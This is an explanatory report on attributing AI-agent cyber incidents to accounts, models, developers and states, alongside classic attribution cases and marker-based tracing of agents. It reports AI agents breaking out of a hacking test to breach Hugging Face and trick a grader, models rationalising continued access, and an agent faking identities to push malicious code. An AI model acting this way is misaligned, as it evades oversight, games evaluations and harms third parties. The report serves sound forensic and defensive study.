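# Attributing a major AI incident to a developer or a state

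## What it means to attribute an AI incident

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an incident. Police do this after burglaries, and intelligence agencies after computer intrusions. When an AI system causes the damage, more parties than usual may be involved: whoever ran the system, the company that trained it, perhaps another company that hosted it, and possibly a government behind one of them. These parties may be in different countries and unaware of each other.

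In July 2026, something broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous AI system that carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had a record of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct what the intruder did, but it did not know which AI model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model without any, but neither was right. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion after breaking out of an internal test of their hacking ability.

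### Agents, weights and logs

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, software executes it and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command.

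Most of the strongest models reach their users through a vendor, a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets customers call it over the internet. The vendor may or may not be the developer, the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person, group or organisation that runs the agent. With an open-weight model the operator can do without a vendor, because the developer has published the weights and anyone can run the model out of the developer's sight. (Plenty of people use open-weight models through a vendor anyway, since large models need expensive hardware. So "open-weight" does not by itself mean that no company has a record of the use.)

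Those records are the logs of what a model received, produced and did, with times and accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vendor's logs cover only half of an incident. The vendor can see the calls to the model and the account behind them, but not what the agent then did. The victim can see only the harmful actions. In July, Hugging Face had one half of the record and OpenAI had the other, and nobody could name the source until the two investigations were connected. When an operator runs the model on its own machines, the vendor has no logs, and the operator holds any that exist.

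### Five questions inside "who did it?"

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose a sequence of criteria for escalating an incident. One of the first, which is easy to overlook, is whether AI was a cause of the harm at all. If it was, asking who did it involves five separate questions.

1. Which machines and accounts carried out the harmful actions?
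2. Which model ran?
3. Who operated it?
4. Who developed it?
5. Did a state direct the operation, or should a state have prevented it?

Answering one of these questions, such as which machines and accounts were used, does not answer the next. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face intrusion its models had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. An investigator who traced the activity only as far as those accounts would have accused people whose only involvement was that their login details had been exposed.

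Often nobody identifies the model involved in an incident. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have used it. In 170 of them, the model is unidentified. The tracker counts only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so the true share with no identified model could well be higher.

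Even when investigators identify the model, its country of origin is a poor guide to the operator's nationality. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face, an American company, analysed the July intrusion on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work. Conversely, Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic, against roughly thirty targets.

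The people who build a tool can have just as little involvement in what others do with it. Artex is a free program that turns any large language model into a hacking agent. A Chinese security engineer released it in August 2026, denied responsibility for other people's crimes with it, and eventually took it down. Copies, variants and a commercial version still circulate, and both criminals and governments use them, according to an FBI alert described in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen evidence of prominent state-backed groups in China using Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report that ties the tool to intrusions at both agencies. Whether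 these findings are right depends on the evidence about the intruders, since a gang in Brazil could use the same Chinese-made tool.

The step from operator to state is a long one even without AI. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, separate whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and hold that a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. Their examples bear them out:

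- Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, has strong technical links to the United States and Israel, but no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it.
- NotPetya spread out of Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Who approved its spread beyond Ukraine is still undocumented.
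- For Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA named China. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence as weak, because the intruders deliberately avoided leaving distinctive traces, and they consider the chain of command impossible to resolve from public sources.

Malik and colleagues assume that a state fields the weapons itself. When an agent runs on a commercial model, there is a developer, and often a vendor, between the agent and the state, so their three levels become five questions here. A state may also be responsible for an operation that it never ordered but should have stopped, and the law has separate tests for ordering an operation and for failing to stop one.

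### Attribution, explanation, liability and blame

Identifying the actor in an AI incident does not explain why it acted. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) rates a set of mostly 2026 incidents separately on actor attribution, defined as confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions, and causal explanation, defined as the stated reason for them. Thirteen of the sixteen entries in its table get a plain "high" for attribution, but only one, an academic experiment on pricing, gets a "high" for explanation. The attribution scores probably overstate the current ability to attribute incidents, because most entries rely on developers' disclosures about their own models, and developers can consult their own logs.

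Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, do not dispute that OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, but they differ on why. Hugging Face's forensic work suggests that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the right answer, and that their written reasoning included the mistaken belief that the grader also checked the method.

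The explanation for an incident can also change after its attribution is firm. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic put the incidents down more to the test set-up than to the models, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it still attributed the incidents to Claude, but concluded that the models' reasoning about the simulation had been biased, because they had interpreted the evidence in the way that let them continue.

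Identifying who acted does not settle legal liability, which depends on duties and fault. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort law (the law of compensation for harm), works through the case of an agent that responded to criticism by publishing a personal attack on the critic without human review. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted the agent and on any warning signs they ignored. The developer may bear the main liability if its system allowed such publication without a review step. Neither party's liability depends on the agent's intent, but something like intent can matter in other areas of law. Even with the developer known, LawAI, a legal research institute, found it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach met every element of the test for mandatory reporting. One element is whether the models used deceptive techniques against their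 own developer, and deception is hard to define for an agent that may simply have tried every available route.

Moral blame is a judgement about what people knew and could have done, and it can fall on someone whom no court would hold liable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers who is responsible for a harmful act in one of its case studies. It discusses the agent, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, and the provider whose training left the model susceptible, but does not choose between them. The paper argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread among them in ways that make it hard to attribute clearly.

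### Four kinds of incident that can look alike

In a deliberate attack, an operator uses a system it controls to do harm. In misuse, the operator is also malicious but uses the model of a vendor that has forbidden such use and may not know of it. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

An accident has no malicious operator. Somebody gives a careless instruction or gets a setting wrong. For example, a price-monitoring agent might flood another company's service with requests. To that company, the flood looks much like an attempt to knock its service offline.

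An agent can also act against its operator's wishes. OpenAI had confined its models to a test environment without direct internet access, but they found and exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. Hugging Face called the intruder an "attacker" throughout its first statement and reported the intrusion to the police. This was reasonable given what it knew, because a criminal gang's agents would have left the same evidence of stolen credentials and spreading access to its systems.

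Some incidents don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. Anthropic's first explanation made its incidents look like accidents, while its second made them look somewhat more like agents acting against their operator's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a case in July that was also hard to classify. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an agent in one of its tests invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute counted this as unsanctioned, but it had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not told it to avoid manipulating people. The maintainer faced what looked like an ordinary criminal trick.

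What separates the four is mostly the operator's intentions and instructions, and the victim sees neither.

### The port case

Suppose AI agents break into the software that container ports use to track and move cargo, and disable it in three countries. Cranes stand idle and ships queue offshore. Nobody claims responsibility. The agents came in through rented servers and hijacked accounts. Among the files they left behind, investigators find Chinese-language text and fragments of model output resembling that of a well-known Chinese open-weight model.

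The case is invented. Four hypotheses fit it, at least at first sight.

| Hypothesis | Model | Operator | Kind of incident | Role of a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state operation | Chinese open-weight model | A Chinese agency or its contractors | Deliberate attack | China directed it |
| Criminals running a downloaded model | Chinese open-weight model | A gang, in any country | Deliberate attack | None directed it; the gang's host country may have failed to stop it |
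| Test agents that left their test | Unreleased American model | An American developer | Agents acting against their operator's wishes, or an accident | None directed it; the United States may have failed to prevent it |
| Third state imitating China | Chinese open-weight model | That state's intelligence service | Deliberate attack | The third state directed it |

Three of the four rows involve the same model, developed by a Chinese company. Proof that this model ran would therefore do very little to distinguish a Chinese operation from a gang or from a false flag, in which someone plants evidence to shift the blame to somebody else. It would be strong evidence against the explanation that American test agents were responsible. But the investigators have only a resemblance to the model, which could be the result of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If the Chinese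 developer had trained its model on an American one's outputs, the two might well write alike. The Chinese text could also have come from agents running an American model, since most large models can write Chinese and agents loose on the internet could have picked up Chinese tools.

In November 2026, Google attributed what its analysts believe is the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The evidence was Russian comments in the code, including a note on where the user should enter the keys for calling a model. Google named no group or state. That seems about right for the evidence, because comments reveal at most the language of whoever wrote the code and, as Artex shows, the writer and the user can be strangers. How far such a clue should shift the odds between the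 four hypotheses needs a separate calculation.

Suspicion between rival governments makes each of the five questions harder. The servers may be in a country that will not let foreign investigators copy them, or whose own copies other governments would not trust. The Chinese developer could compare the fragments with its own model and an American developer could search its own test logs, but each government might discount the other side's result. Intelligence agencies may know who the operator is but withhold the proof because showing it would expose their methods. Each side tends to regard the other's AI companies as arms of the state, so naming a developer comes close to naming a country. Investigators learn little from a denial, since an innocent government and a guilty one would both issue it. Gomez and Machado note that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's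 systems and were detected only by national intelligence services and investigative journalists. In such a case, governments that are themselves parties to the dispute hold much of the evidence at first.

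## How cyber operations are traced to the people behind them

Investigators of the port attack would start with methods that governments and security companies developed to trace human hackers. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels.

At the tactical level, technicians collect malicious programs, server logs and network addresses to work out how the intruders got in and which commands they ran. At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other information, such as the political situation and the preparation the attack needed, and weigh competing hypotheses about what kind of attacker it was. For example, Stuxnet's developers needed exact details of Iran's centrifuges, centrifuges of the same type to test on, and four or five software flaws that nobody had yet reported. Very few governments could have obtained all of these.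 At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible and why, check the conclusion for weaknesses, and decide how to respond.

Of the five questions inside "who did it?", the tactical level mostly answers the one about machines and accounts. The operator and the state come into view higher up. (In 2014 nobody needed to ask which model ran.)

Attribution tends to become less certain as investigators move from the technical evidence to the people responsible and their motives, because code can show how a program spreads through a network but rarely why somebody wrote it. Investigators don't always work in that order, though. An intelligence agency may learn from an intercepted phone call who is behind an intrusion before any technician has noticed it.

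### What each clue is worth

Hackers, like other programmers, reuse code to save time. How strongly shared code connects two operations depends on who else could have had it. The link between Stuxnet and Duqu, a spying program found later, is strong because they share key modules that were not in circulation, and the security company Symantec concluded that Duqu's creators had Stuxnet's source code, not just copies of the finished program. By contrast, two groups that both use Mimikatz, a free password-stealing tool, may have nothing else in common. Anyone who has captured a group's malware can also easily fake a link by copying pieces of it, and Cisco Talos, a security research group, warns that some attackers do this to frustrate analysts. Shared malware can also result from cooperation between groups. ESET's *Gamaredon X Turla collab* describes a machine in Ukraine on which Turla, a Russian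 espionage group, issued commands through the malware of another group, Gamaredon.

Servers and domain names can also link operations, because attackers reuse them to save money and effort. A rented server leaves registration records with the hosting company. A server the attackers own may reveal their location, while a hijacked one leads to an innocent owner. Attackers can easily route an attack through another country. Using a particular rival group's servers is harder because they have to break into them first, but British and American agencies reported in 2019 that Turla had taken over an Iranian group's servers and tools.

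When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, part of their evidence was that the officers' infrastructure was active during Shanghai office hours and off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. This pattern shows a time zone and suggests an employer. It is also one of the easiest clues to fake, because anyone can set a clock wrong or work nights. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators still widely use such patterns to corroborate what they already suspect. That seems risky, since a competent forger will plant what the investigators expect to find.

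Code can contain two kinds of language traces, the language settings of the computer it was written on and the words the programmer chose. In Careto, an espionage program exposed in 2014, the Russian company Kaspersky found Spanish settings and an encryption key apparently named after a Spanish oath. A programmer can change the settings in a minute, but faking slang convincingly took someone who knew the language well, at least in 2014. Even genuine slang would have narrowed the origin only to the roughly twenty countries where Spanish is an official language.

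The choice of targets is better evidence of motive. Thieves want credit card numbers, while intelligence agencies want political and military documents. One Turla operation searched infected machines for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". An attacker can easily add a decoy search term, but spending years on victims of no interest would take far more work. Targets are weaker evidence of which government is responsible, because several governments usually want the same documents.

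Investigators can sometimes identify an organisation through one of its members. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the online name "cpyy", which he had seen in a series of intrusions, to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs online in a folder called "office", and details in them matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army signals unit. Someone could invent such a person to mislead investigators, but they would have to start years ahead.

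Intercepted communications and human sources can show who gave an order, which evidence on a victim's computer almost never can. Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American bodies, came to light in 1998. Investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepts, human sources and old satellite images, which they used to check whether suspect buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. Together, this evidence linked the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Intelligence services have faked both intercepts and human sources, but doing so is difficult. To fake an intercept, an attacker has to know which channel the other side is listening to, and to fake a human source, he has to run a double agent.

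The clues that are hardest to fake are thus mostly the ones that governments refuse to show anyone.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, staff at Sony Pictures in California found a picture of a skeleton on their screens, with a threat from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Malware erased data on thousands of computers. The attackers leaked unreleased films, salaries and executives' emails. In mid-December they threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un.

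On 19 December the FBI named the North Korean government as responsible and gave three reasons. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, its encryption and the way it deleted data. Internet addresses written into the malware had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools were similar to those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods.

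Several security experts, including Bruce Schneier and Marc Rogers, were unconvinced by the FBI's reasons. They argued that similar code proves little because malware circulates, and that anyone could have used some of the addresses as relays. The attackers' first email to Sony executives demanded money and did not mention the film. Norse, a security company, suspected a former employee. The skeptics also questioned the FBI's third reason, because it depended on the earlier attack having been attributed correctly.

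In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the Sony Pictures hackers had several times carelessly connected without a relay, from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. He did not publish the records. Later that month, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. This would explain why the government was confident and why it disclosed so little, but outsiders could not check Comey's statement or the agency's intercepts.

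In September 2018, the Justice Department made public evidence about the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures when it unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. An FBI agent's affidavit of more than 170 pages drew on about a hundred search warrants. It connected email and social media accounts behind the attack, through shared devices and addresses, to accounts that Park used at a North Korean front company. It also tied the same group to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to the WannaCry malware. In 2021, prosecutors charged two more men and said all three belonged to North Korean military intelligence. North Korea has denied that Park exists, and no court has tested the evidence at trial.

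The affidavit makes a strong case, mainly because so many separate records would have to be wrong in the same way. The doubters were probably wrong about the culprit, though they had a point that the evidence published in December 2014 did not establish who it was. The American government did not make a detailed case public until almost four years later.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, the Games' website went down, spectators could not print their tickets and reporters lost their Wi-Fi. The cause was a program that spread through networks and wiped files. It also hit two hotels, a supplier of ski resort software and the French IT company Atos, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

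Analysts soon found that parts of the program resembled the work of Chinese groups, and other parts the work of Lazarus, which security companies hold responsible for the Sony attack. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* treated these unrelated overlaps as a possible sign of a false flag.

The best clue against Lazarus was a hidden record called the Rich header. Microsoft's standard programming tools add this record to the Windows programs they build, listing the compilers used, their versions and the number of components each produced. Few people know it exists. The file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same Rich header as an older Lazarus program, which suggested that somebody had built both on the same set-up.

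Kaspersky's analysts, who had access to an infected server at a Pyeongchang hotel, checked whether the header matched the program it was attached to. Their account on Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, goes through the test:

1. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from 1998.
2. The program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolset came out, and its start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
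3. The analysts rebuilt an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header.

Somebody had therefore copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found another version of the wiper, compiled shortly after the attack on the hotels, which had a genuine header and no longer waited an hour before shutting machines down. Its makers had apparently been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

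In Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, a company researcher compared the header to someone else's DNA left at a crime scene. The comparison is apt and also shows the finding's limit. Kaspersky had removed the main reason to suspect North Korea but still did not know who was behind the attack. North Korea could in principle have forged its own fingerprint so that someone would expose the forgery, though that would have been a strange risk to take.

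Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, traced the attack to Russia by ignoring the wiper and starting with a booby-trapped Word document sent to people connected with the Olympics, as the journalist Andy Greenberg later recounted. He found similar documents aimed at Ukrainian targets and followed the servers behind them to a domain that hackers had used against American election boards in 2016. American prosecutors had attributed that campaign to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. To fake this evidence, somebody would have had to start planting it two years before the Games or take over the GRU's infrastructure.

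On 19 October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer, in the same indictment that covered NotPetya. The British government accused Russia the same day, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites. Russia had a motive, since the International Olympic Committee had barred its national team over doping.

The finding by Kaspersky, a Russian company, helped to clear North Korea of an attack that Western governments later attributed to Russia. Anyone with copies of the two programs could repeat the test, which is true of very little evidence in this field, so people could accept the finding without trusting Kaspersky.

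### Turla, July 2026

On 13 July 2026, France and the European Union attributed the Turla campaigns to the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Turla has been active since at least 2004. The French work came from C4, a coordination centre that brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the armaments directorate and the military cyber command. C4 could therefore combine forensic evidence with secret intelligence, much as the Moonlight Maze investigators had.

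France published a fair amount. In the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), the government names Unit 61240 as the part of the 16th Centre responsible for France. It lists four sets of targets:

- email accounts at the Ministry for the Armed Forces, since 2017
- the network of the French embassy in Moscow, in 2018
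- a server in the judicial sector, in 2019
- a research institute working for the defence industry, in February 2025

C4 also released a technical report, CERT-FR's *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set* (2026). According to Defence24's *Europe exposes Russia's cyber war*, the report places Unit 61240 in Krasnoye Selo near Saint Petersburg, lists eleven Russian interception centres and describes Turla's methods and malware.

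Clubic's *La France accuse officiellement la Russie de cyberespionnage avec Turla* (2026) notes that the United States, Estonia, the Czech Republic and Ukraine had already tied Turla to Moscow. CERT-FR's sources include Estonian and Czech intelligence reports and years of research by security companies.

Neither official statement contains the evidence linking the hacked computers to the Russian unit. The French ministry refers only to "imputation work" within C4. The *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains no technical evidence. France could plausibly have learned from intercepts, a human source or an ally that Unit 61240 in particular is assigned to France, but this is guesswork.

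The EU also blamed the 16th Centre for sabotage in Poland, where attackers had struck the energy system in December 2025. That attribution had been in dispute. Paganini (2026), in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid*, quotes the Slovak security company ESET, which attributed the attack with "medium confidence" to Sandworm because the malware resembled Sandworm's earlier wipers. Sandworm is the GRU group behind Olympic Destroyer. Poland's cyber response team instead linked the attack to a group called Berserk Bear, which the FBI had connected to the 16th Centre, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. Two competent teams thus named rival Russian services. Both answers lead to Moscow, so the disagreement matters little for whether to blame Russia, but it matters a lot for whom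 to charge or sanction. (Even the damage is in dispute. CyberScoop reported that half a million people lost heat, while ESET knew of no successful disruption.)

### Degrees of confidence and secret evidence

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem that is either solvable or unsolvable. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill and resources, the time they have, and how careful the attacker was. Governments spend more when the damage is greater. Attackers reliably make mistakes, and one may be enough to trace them. Investigators should therefore state their conclusions as probabilities, as ESET did. The record gives this view some support. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, holds that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed.

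The opposing view is that if the decisive evidence is secret, outsiders can only decide whether to trust the government that has it. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, find no credible mechanism for validating the facts behind states' accusations. After workshops with officials and academics, they concluded that states with strong cyber capabilities have little interest in creating one because they think they can manage alone. States with weaker capabilities were more open to it.

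Governments have given outsiders reasons to treat their attributions with caution. In *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie*, Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire (2025) recall how Britain and the United States used intelligence to win support for invading Iraq in 2003, and note that misleading disclosures can destroy public trust. They also quote a former head of ANSSI, who sees attribution to a state as ultimately a political decision taken at a very high level. A guilty government can also exploit the secrecy around evidence. When Romania blamed Turla for an attack on a government body, the Russian embassy replied that Romania had provided no evidence (EconoTimes, *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla*, 2026).

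Rid and Buchanan are mostly right that a well-equipped government can find out who was behind an operation, but the sceptics are right that it may be unable to prove this to others. In the Sony case, the American government probably knew the answer within weeks but could not show it. Rid and Buchanan themselves favour publishing more, partly because outside experts then improve the analysis, as happened with Stuxnet. But attackers also learn from what is published which mistakes to avoid, and an agency may lose its source. According to Jalabert and colleagues, another reason for France's restraint before 2025 was that it has less intelligence coverage than the Five Eyes (the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and so is less able to cross-check its own conclusions. A country with this limitation would also have difficulty checking another country's findings.

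### When an agent does the hacking

Working hours lose most of their value as evidence when AI agents run the attack, because agents can operate at any hour. The operator's schedule may still show in the times at which they start the agents or approve a step, but there may be only a few of these a week. Language is also weaker evidence, because a model can write comments in idiomatic Korean or Russian, including slang, for an operator who doesn't speak the language. But if investigators recover the instructions the operator gave the agents, those may still be in the operator's own words.

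AI agents make code harder to use as evidence of who is behind an attack. An agent can write a new tool for each target, which leaves less shared code to find. When two attacks do look alike, the resemblance may come from the model or from a public framework such as Artex, both of which unrelated people use. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in which the attackers had assembled their tool from two open-source frameworks, and investigators could not tell which model it ran.

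An attack's sophistication also becomes weaker evidence of who was behind it. Analysts used to rule out small groups when an attack was sophisticated, but a small group can now get that sophistication from a model. Stuxnet required more than skill, such as the right centrifuges to test on, and requirements like that would still narrow the field. Restraint becomes harder to interpret as well. Richard Clarke, a former American counter-terrorism official, thought Stuxnet's careful checks on its targets felt like the work of Washington lawyers, but similar caution in an AI agent might come from the model's training.

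The choice of targets still helps analysts identify who is behind an operation, as long as a person made that choice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of a test, so asking which government wanted the company's data would not have led an analyst to the source.

Servers are better evidence, because an agent has to reach its victims through machines that someone has rented or hijacked. Lee reports that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that a Chinese contractor had built for clients including China's Ministry of State Security. People built that system, but agents could use a similar one, and its domains and records would be just as exposed to investigators.

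Intercepts and human sources lose the least value, because officials still have to decide on, pay for and report on an operation. In the port case, investigators could use them to distinguish a Chinese operation from a third state's imitation of one. They would be less useful if test agents had escaped from an American developer, because nobody would have ordered the attack and there would be nothing to intercept until the developer's staff realised what had happened and began to talk about it.

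## Tracing an agent to an account, a model and a developer

AI agents obscure many of the clues investigators use to identify human hackers, but they can leave traces of their own. If an agent runs on a vendor's model, the vendor probably has a record of the agent's work under a customer's account. The text an agent writes may show which model produced it, and therefore who developed that model, though the developer may have had nothing to do with the incident.

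### From an agent to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's records with the vendor's. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a marker in text the agent will read. The agent passes that text to its model, so the marker appears in the vendor's logs, next to the account.

The simplest marker is a string that occurs nowhere else, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a message to a customer-service agent. The protocol has four steps:

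1. The authority picks its markers at random, keeps the choice secret and places them where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, for example to the next machine on a network, and leave a marked file there that raises an alert when something opens it.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the text and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
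3. It sends the markers and this time window to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those that contain enough of the markers. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

Because the time window is narrow, the vendor only has to search the sessions running at that moment, not its whole archive. The vendor does the search itself, so the authority never sees other customers' conversations.

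Exact strings can be lost even when nobody is trying to remove them. Speech recognition can mishear a code, and some agents summarise a web page before passing it to the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore add a second type of marker, a feature of the content such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many callers are angry, so a single feature can't identify anyone, and the authority uses a random combination of features. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from a list of thirty. The vendor runs a small classifier over each session and counts a match if it finds, say, at least three of the five.

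Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, on web pages, and on a hacking agent working through fifteen practice challenges. They recovered every code they put into a conversation and every random string they planted in the practice servers' responses. Even when a language model condensed the web pages first, the best-placed strings got through more than 60% of the time. The results for combinations of five features were as follows.

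| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after rewording | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

If a vendor had 100,000 conversations running during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches alongside the right one. Chocron and colleagues also tried a stricter rule for conversations, six features out of nine, which cut the rate to 0.2%. That would still leave 200 innocent matches, and the rule missed a fifth of the marked conversations.

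Marking the agent a second time with new features would help a lot. If the errors were independent, only 0.2% of the 200 conversations would match again, which is less than one. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since a long conversation contains more features and so has more chances to match each time. A long random string avoids the problem because it almost never appears by chance.

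The figures have other limitations. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The false-match rate for the hacking agent comes from only 150 sessions. The share of marked conversations found fell to 19% against an operator who knew the full list of features, although the share for web pages stayed at 94%.

The protocol also assumes that the operator is using a vendor's model, that the authority can get text to the agent, and that the vendor is honest.

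The last of these is the hardest to accept in a dispute between governments. After the port attack, neither Washington nor Beijing would believe the other side's vendor if it said its logs contained no match. A match would be more convincing if it embarrassed the vendor's own country. An American vendor that traced the attack to an American developer's test account would have little reason to make that up.

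Planting a marker for the agents to read would also be difficult in the port case, because they might have stopped before anyone could do it. But Chocron and colleagues define a marker to include any long enough piece of text that the agent read and that no other session contained in the same period. A port's computers are full of such text, including container numbers, booking references and the names of internal servers. Investigators could list what the agents had opened, with times, and ask vendors to search for it. Chocron and colleagues tested only strings they had planted, but the search would be the same.

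They also concede that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents. Investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and court orders to trace an agent to its operator. But each incident needs a separate investigation, and agents may cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them. Governments would make that effort anyway after an attack on ports in three countries, so the protocol would mainly make the investigation faster. Even then, an account is only a lead, because the customer may have registered under a false name or had the account stolen.

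### Recognising a model

Even without a vendor account to trace, investigators may be able to work out which model ran. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes one model from others and usually comes from the model's own characteristics. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal added deliberately. Researchers look for fingerprints in the model's weights or in its answers.

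Comparing weights is the more reliable method. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. If someone instead trains an existing model further, the new weights usually stay close enough to the old ones to show the connection. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test correctly identified every pair with a common origin among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

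That test needs both sets of weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but investigators can get the intruder's copy only if police seize the intruder's machine or the intruder leaves a copy behind.

The alternative is to question the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes methods that use specially designed prompts to elicit a model's inherent behaviour and compare its answers with those of the presumed original. *Stemma* (2026) sorts a model's free-form answers into fixed categories and checks which inputs lead to which category, on the assumption that a descendant inherits this pattern even if its wording has changed. It reports clearly better results than four rival methods. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) considers such tests less reliable than comparing weights, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

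*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports error rates for a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test checks whether a suspect model continues a text in the same way as its presumed parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, many of which had received further training, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. A model's parent can therefore usually be identified even after further training. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind the most capable agents, for which the error rates might be different.

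A test that gets one match in ten or twenty wrong is good enough for a company deciding which competitors to look at more closely, but it is a poor basis for accusing a government, especially if investigators have compared the suspect model with hundreds of others and picked the closest.

These tests require a model that investigators can question, but in the port case they have only fragments of text that somebody's agents left behind. If one of the agents were still running and reading messages, investigators could perhaps question it by sending it some. Otherwise they need a test that works on the text alone.

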